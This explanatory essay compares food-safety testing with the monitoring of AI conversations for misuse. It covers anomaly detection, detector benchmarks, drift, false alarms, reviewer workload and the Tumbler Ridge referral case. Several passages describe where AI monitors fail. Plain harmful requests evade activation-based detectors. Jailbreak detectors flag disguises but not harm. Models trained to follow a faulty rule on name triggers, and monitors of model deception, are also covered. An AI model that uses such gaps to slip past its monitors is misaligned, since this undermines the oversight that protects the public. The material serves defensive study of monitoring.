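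A company can also look for unusual groups of conversations. Software turns a summary of each conversation into an embedding and groups nearby embeddings, and a language model writes a short description of each group. An analyst can then read a few thousand descriptions instead of millions of conversations, and may notice a kind of misuse nobody had thought to search for.

Counting the conversations in each group every day can reveal changes. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a day, random variation in the number of false flags would hide 50 extra harmful exchanges. But if all 50 fell in one group that normally has about 20 exchanges a day, that group's count would jump to about 70. Chance alone would move the count by only about 4.5 in either direction, so the jump would be obvious.

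Alarm thresholds work less well when a company watches many groups. With 10,000 groups and a threshold of three standard deviations, chance alone would produce about 14 false alarms a day. Real traffic also jumps for harmless reasons, such as school exams or a news story about a poisoning. Smaller groups make a small campaign easier to detect, but their descriptions reveal more about individual users. Rao and colleagues note this conflict with privacy when discussing Clio, an Anthropic tool for analysing conversations, and add that patterns found in one AI system may not hold in another.

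### Tests on unfamiliar behaviour and misuse

Anomaly detection often misses misuse because harmful requests can look normal to the detector. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a detector that measures how far a prompt's activations depart from normal across all of a model's layers. The detector flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on one model and between 61% and 92% on three others. A detector trained on labelled examples did much better with the same models, scoring a harmful request higher than a harmless one in at least 98.6% of pairs. The activations therefore contained the information needed to tell them apart, but distance from normal was a poor way to extract it, especially on the smaller models.

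Anomaly detectors can flag harmless text because it looks unusual. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) concerns misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, rather than misuse by its users. One of its anomaly detectors, which used the Mahalanobis distance, wrongly flagged 98.4% of harmless samples in Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili samples to the detector's training data reduced that rate to 7.6%, and the detector still caught about as much misbehaviour as before.

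Correcting a false alarm can therefore be easy once someone has found its cause. But a company with users around the world would have to do this for many languages, subjects and writing styles. And 7.6% is still far too high for a monitor that reads all traffic. The researchers also found that adding anomaly detection to an ordinary safety classifier helped it catch unforeseen misbehaviour, but even their best detectors missed most cases in some difficult sets of examples, including one of insecure code.

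A detector that works on one task may fail on another. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained names such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained names such as Bob. They trained the strictest versions of their detectors only on examples of correct behaviour on easy questions. They then checked whether the detectors gave higher scores to the faulty behaviour on harder questions.

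No detector worked on every model and task. Detectors did well on some tasks, particularly arithmetic. On the other tasks, every detector's average error with Llama 3.1 8B was above 0.2, and many were close to guessing, which scores 0.5 on this measure. Wu and Wei used the same measure for probes.

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on most tasks, probably because the detector had been reacting to the unfamiliar name instead of the faulty reasoning. This is a general risk in tests of anomaly detection, because the bad examples often differ from the good ones in ways unrelated to the danger.

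Targeted detectors can sometimes recognise new examples of a familiar kind of misuse. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) trains a detector on known jailbreaks, prompts worded to make a model ignore its safety rules. The detector was more than 90% accurate on two collections of jailbreaks that were not in its training data, for most of the four models tested. This doesn't show that it would recognise a different kind of misuse.

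*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) examined a wider range of misuse. It compared five specialised detectors on the market with general language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The test used 990 plainly worded prompts, which were harmless, borderline or harmful in one of 11 ways, and more than 5,000 disguised versions.

| Detector | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | False-positive rate |
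|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general model) | 87% | 87% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general model) | 79% | 90% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (specialised, built on GPT-3.5) | 86% | 80% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 67% | 78% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 5% | 55% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 0.2% | 80% | 0.0% |

The paper's results table appears to swap the headings for plain and disguised prompts, so the columns here follow the paper's separate breakdown by type of harm.

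LLM Guard flagged most of the disguised prompts but almost none of the plain ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the disguise rather than the harm. This is partly by design, since Prompt Guard, for example, was built to detect attempts to manipulate a model. Relying on such a detector to catch every kind of harmful request is like testing cheese for *Listeria* and assuming it contains no toxins.

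The paper's title refers to an argument in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting many kinds of misuse requires a general model's broad understanding. Their results support this for the detectors they tested, although GPT-4 may have had an advantage. GPT-4 proposed the original labels, and people systematically checked only the borderline and harmful ones, so its low false-positive rate may partly reflect agreement with its own labels. The researchers did keep a separate set of prompts for evaluating it.

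The test also left out the systems that large AI companies use on their own models, including constitutional classifiers, which are general language models with extra training, so their design fits the paper's argument. The test used single prompts and models that are now well out of date, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Even GPT-4's false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce 150,000 false flags in 10 million harmless exchanges.

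A general model still depends on a definition of harm. GPT-4 flagged every harmful prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 30% of those that sought expert advice. The other general models did no better in that category. Some of these misses may be disagreements about what counts as harmful. A general model's own refusals are also an imperfect substitute for a separate monitor. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the prompts that, when asked separately, it classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

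### Drift and recalibration

Any detector can drift, meaning that it becomes less accurate because it or the things it measures change. In a biosensor, antibodies and enzymes break down, and proteins and fats from food can foul the surface so that less of the target reaches it. Tsegay and colleagues describe an enzyme sensor for meat freshness that kept 65% of its initial performance after 33 days in storage.

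Thapa and Chen's positive control guards against this kind of loss. Without it, if their sensor lost 35% of its signal, a contaminated sample that should read 12% would read 7.8%. The test would miss the contamination because the threshold is 8.55%.

A control corrects for changes in the sensor but not for changes in normal food or water. Harvests vary so much that *IsoFoodTrack*, a database for checking where foods come from, recommends collecting new reference data for fruit and vegetables every year. In the EPA's trial, developers trained their programs in one season and had to run them in others, without the adjustments a utility would normally make. Nichani and colleagues warn that non-targeted methods may need revalidation when instruments, databases or the foods themselves change, and they doubt whether institutions will be willing to pay for it.

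The traffic a classifier monitors can change quickly, even though its software does not wear out. A new product may attract programmers who paste in thousands of lines of code, or users who write in a language that was rare in the training data. A new model also needs new probes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automatic checks of the parts that change fastest and a new review after each major change. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it is hard to make sure a vendor's new features can be monitored before they go into use.

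The simplest way to recalibrate a classifier is to score a recent sample of traffic and move the threshold until the flag rate returns to its previous level. This can hide a loss of sensitivity. The first detector in the earlier threshold example gives harmless exchanges an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3. Suppose the harmless traffic changes and its average score rises to 0.5.

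| | Threshold | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3.0 | 0.13% | 50% |
| After the change | 3.0 | 0.62% | 50% |
| After recalibration | 3.5 | 0.13% | 31% |

Someone watching only the flag rate would think recalibration had solved the problem. To notice the loss, the company has to rescore a set of known harmful exchanges, as a positive control, every time it moves the threshold. It also has to update that set, because old examples may not resemble current misuse. If the loss is too large, the company can retrain the classifier on the new traffic instead of moving the threshold.

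An anomaly detector retrained on recent data may learn to treat a hazard as normal. CANARY compares new readings with those from roughly the last two days, which lets it adjust to the seasons, but a contaminant that built up slowly over several weeks might never look unusual. EPA's trial did not test this, because all of its events lasted less than a day. An AI company faces the same risk if it adds last month's conversations to the data it uses to define normal traffic, because they may include a misuse campaign. The 20 Swahili samples were safe to add because the researchers knew they were harmless. With live traffic, someone has to investigate the flagged conversations before adding them.

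## What happens after an alert

An alert prevents harm only if it leads to action in time. Food producers can hold food until the test result arrives. AI companies can briefly hold back an answer, but many of their other ways of responding to an alert depend on people reading the flagged conversations.

### Holding meat until the result

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) takes samples at meat and poultry plants. A laboratory first runs a quick screening test for a harmful bacterium, and if it is negative, the plant can sell the batch. A positive result is only presumptive, because the test may have reacted to dead cells or a harmless relative. The laboratory then tries to grow the bacterium. If that confirms the result, the plant has to destroy the batch or make it safe, for example by cooking it.

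For years, FSIS asked but did not require plants to hold a tested batch until the result came. FSIS (2011) acknowledged that plants did not do this consistently and that contaminated meat was reaching the market. FSIS's *Not Applying the Mark of Inspection Pending Certain Test Results* (2012) required plants to hold batches from February 2013 for products such as ground beef tested for *E. coli* O157:H7 and ready-to-eat food tested for *Listeria*. The plant may move the batch to another warehouse but may not sell it. FSIS aims to have most negative results within one or two days, while a presumptive positive takes longer because the bacteria have to grow.

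The plant pays for storage and loses shelf life, even if the alarm is false. Small producers objected that fresh sausage or chicken salad might spoil before the result arrived. FSIS replied that they could make a smaller batch on the day of the test, clean the equipment, and sell whatever they made afterwards.

FSIS exempted poultry tested for drug residues from the rule, because the batches are large and past tests had found few problems. It also exempted raw poultry tested for *Salmonella*, which it did not then class as an adulterant in that product. Thapa and Chen's sensor, even if perfect, would therefore not have triggered a compulsory hold on raw chicken.

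If contaminated meat has left the plant, FSIS asks for a recall. FSIS's *Managing Adulterated or Misbranded Meat, Poultry, and Egg Products* distinguishes a recall from stock recovery, in which a company removes food that is still under its control. A recall is less reliable because people may already have eaten the food. Fox Business' *Chicken Caesar wraps sold in 2 states may contain deadly Listeria* describes wraps made in June 2026 that had gone to convenience stores in Minnesota and Wisconsin. After a routine FSIS test found *Listeria*, the agency had to warn people to check their refrigerators.

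One positive result can also cast doubt on food that passed its own test. Meat+Poultry reports that beef trimmings were recalled, even though they had tested negative, because the plant had made them next to batches that tested positive. Similarly, an AI company can recheck an account's other conversations after finding one harmful exchange.

### What an AI company can do with a flag

OpenAI pauses an answer on the user's screen while it runs a second check, which is the closest equivalent to holding meat during testing. The pause is short because the second check is also done by software. But the company cannot recall a dangerous answer once the user has read it.

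Other responses take longer. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read a flagged exchange in the context of the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, who can appeal. If they see an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company tells the police. Anthropic also sometimes shares information about misuse with authorities.

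| Response | Can it be undone? | Who bears the cost of a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a batch of meat | Yes, apart from lost shelf life | The producer |
| Blocking an answer | Usually, if the user can try again | The user |
| Falling back to a weaker model | Usually | The user, often only slightly |
| Having staff review an account | No, because they have already read the conversations | The user, who loses privacy, and the company, which pays the staff |
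| Banning an account | Yes, on appeal, but not the time without access | The user |
| Referring someone to the police | No | The user, the user's family and the police |

Under the cost rule for thresholds, a company can block an answer on weaker evidence than it needs for a police referral. The table also shows that a meat producer pays for a false alarm, so it has a reason to want a more specific test. But in AI monitoring, false alarms mostly harm users, and the company may notice only if they complain or leave.

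According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) attributes his release to delays in the investigation, so the release does not show that he was innocent. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The alert may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to a wrongful detention.

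### How false alarms weaken the response

Axelsson doubted that people would keep responding to alarms that are mostly wrong. Hospitals call this problem alarm fatigue, meaning that staff become less sensitive to alarms because they hear so many.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in a California hospital's five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients in 77 beds. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which came to 187 a day at each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

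Four nurses with research training used other signals, such as blood pressure, to check 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

These counts show how many alarms staff faced but not how they responded. Drew and colleagues also describe a death in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed, but one death cannot show how common the problem is. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but have not established how strong the link is.

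Experiments can measure the effect on people's decisions more directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000. Salting therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of frost was above 20%, so even good advice to salt would often be a false alarm.

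PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes an experiment with 354 students, some of whom received advice from a computer on whether to salt roads. At the standard setting, 29 of the computer's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms. When 38 of 56 were false alarms, the students followed the advice less often, trusted the forecasts less and earned less. The effect was moderate.

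In an experiment where students used a computer's frost warnings to make decisions for prizes, reducing false alarms slightly below the standard setting made no significant difference. A very low false alarm rate led to worse decisions, probably because the computer then missed more frosts. Telling students the probability of frost helped more than reducing false alarms. Staff who review AI flags may respond differently from these students, but a company could cheaply try showing them how likely each flag is to be correct.

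Driving studies give less consistent results. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false alarm were slower to make way for an emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true ones. A second false alarm made no further difference. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites other simulator studies in which drivers responded to about the same share of warnings even when false-alarm rates differed.

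Engineers who design control rooms set numerical targets for how often alarms should occur. According to Control Global's *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2*, EEMUA 191, an industrial guideline first published in 1999, describes fewer than one alarm per ten minutes as "very likely to be acceptable" for an operator. Emerson, which sells control systems, says industry standards allow at most 12 new alarms an hour over the long term. HSE, the British safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

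These limits are easy to exceed. HPOG describes explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998 that killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which went off 300 to 400 times a day. That is about 12 to 17 an hour, only slightly more than Emerson's limit.

### Reviewing 5,000 flags a day

The detector in the earlier worked example raises about 5,000 flags a day. If a person spends five minutes on each, the work takes

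5,000 × 5 minutes = 25,000 minutes, or about 417 hours

That is about 52 eight-hour shifts every day. If reviewers work five days a week, the company needs about 73 of them, before allowing for breaks, holidays or illness.

At five minutes per flag, a reviewer handles 12 flags an hour, the maximum in Emerson's summary. At the more comfortable rate of one every ten minutes, the company would need 104 shifts. Reviewers may manage a faster pace than plant operators, who have other work to do between alarms, but five minutes is a short time to review a conversation that has gone on for weeks.

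Only 9 of the day's flags are correct, so a reviewer would see about one harmful exchange every six shifts, among more than 500 harmless ones. If reviewers became careless and dismissed a third of the harmful exchanges flagged to them, the company would act on 60% of all harmful exchanges instead of 90%, even though the detector's measured sensitivity would not change.

Too few reviewers would also cause delays. With 40 shifts a day, the company could review 3,840 flags, and the backlog would grow by 1,160 a day. After 30 days it would reach 34,800 flags, about nine days' work. If reviewers took the oldest first, they would reach a new flag about nine days after the exchange. A more sensitive detector with more false alarms would make the wait longer.

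The company could have software sort the flags first. The second test described earlier would leave about 59 flags a day, or five hours of reading, but it would miss slightly more harms.

### Reports that police could not use

Even a correct alert may not include enough information for anyone to act on. US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

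| Reports linked to generative AI in 2025 | Number, at least |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users who engaged with or altered an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse material with text prompts | 30,000 |
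| Other reports of abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Most of the rise came from Amazon scanning data it had gathered to train AI models, though it could be mistaken for a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Stanford CIS explains that the company compared the files' hashes, or digital fingerprints, with a database of known abuse material. The matches were to images of real victims, and Amazon removed them before training, as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports.

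These flags were therefore probably nearly all correct, and they kept the material out of Amazon's models. But the reports did not identify offenders or victims. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports actionable.

NCMEC does not publish a count of usable AI-related reports. If Amazon's are excluded, at most about 400,000 of the 1.5 million (27%) could have been usable. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports (about 12% of the total) that involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made abuse material. Some of the 133,000 unclear reports may still have helped police identify a suspect. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026, so a company can sometimes solve this problem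 by collecting and sending better information.

NCMEC also has to find the most urgent cases quickly. In 2025 it received 21.3 million reports of all kinds and escalated about 53,000, or one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. It found these through companies' warnings, internal alerts and manual review.

Hashes save staff much of the work because once they have labelled a file, software recognises exact copies. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted were unique. Staff check a file at least three times before sharing its hash with companies, and that label can then settle thousands of later cases. Hashes are less useful for reviewing AI conversations, because two users rarely write exactly the same thing.

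### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described violent scenarios. Employees debated whether to tell the police, according to CGTN (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's rules required for a referral.

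On February 10, 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The detector had raised its alert more than seven months earlier, so there was plenty of time to act.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. O'Leary disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police published the shooter's name. Closing a dangerous person's account does not remove the hazard the way destroying a contaminated batch does at a meat plant.

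OpenAI had changed its referral rules before the letter. A user no longer had to mention a target, means and time before staff could contact the police, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated thresholds.

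Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police from July to September 2026. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not publish how many led to arrests, how many were mistaken or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

The new rules lower the threshold for a referral, which should catch more real threats but also send police to more harmless people. If one in 50 of the people OpenAI refers would otherwise attack someone, 200 referrals could prevent at most four attacks, and police would investigate 196 people who would not have attacked anyone. Many people would accept that trade, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to judge it.

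After an attack, people can also easily overestimate how clear the warning was. The legal column *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026) points out that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were or whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Victims and their families allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that managers decided only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved.

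By October, people affected by the shooting had filed 37 lawsuits. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). More evidence may emerge, since OpenAI has lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

The 정 column also identifies a problem with incentives, because a company that searches for dangerous conversations may face more liability than one that never looks. Some meat producers raised a similar concern with FSIS, warning that they might test less often if they had to hold every batch they tested themselves. FSIS applied the holding requirement only to its own tests. Making companies liable for ignoring alerts could discourage monitoring, unless the law also requires them to monitor.

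### Automated decisions, human review and privacy

Software has to make the decisions that take seconds, because no company could have people read 10 million exchanges a day. People are more useful when a decision depends on context, such as whether a threat is part of a novel. Human review can correct some of a detector's mistakes, but it also adds its own. People had already reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account when OpenAI decided not to refer it, and trained raters often disagree about what is harmful.

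Whether software or a person should decide how to respond probably depends on whether the response can be undone. Software can block an answer or switch to a weaker model, because a mistake usually does little damage. A person should decide on a police referral, even if that takes longer. Where software sorts the flags first, staff should also read a random sample of those it dismissed. In the staffing example, reading 1% of the roughly 5,000 dismissed flags would take about four hours a day and could reveal a common mistake.

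Human review also intrudes on users' privacy. In the example without automated sorting, reviewers would read about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day, or 1.8 million a year. Many would probably concern illness, violence or other subjects that people do not want to share with strangers. Reviewers who need context have to read more than the flagged exchange. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and requires them to keep it confidential. Automated sorting reduces the number of conversations that people read, though software still processes them all.

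A company has to store conversations to review them later, and governments can then ask for them. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025, 62 of which led to disclosure. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 such requests in the first half of 2026. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the increase may partly reflect growth in use.

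Sharing less of a conversation does not always protect the user. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts have also stressed the need to examine the full context of such conversations. The missing replies could make the messages look more or less serious.

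A company could protect most users' privacy by quickly deleting conversations its detectors had not flagged. But it could not then search old traffic after learning of a new kind of misuse or discovering that a detector had been switched off. Anthropic could check the 133 million exchanges its classifiers had missed only because it had kept them.
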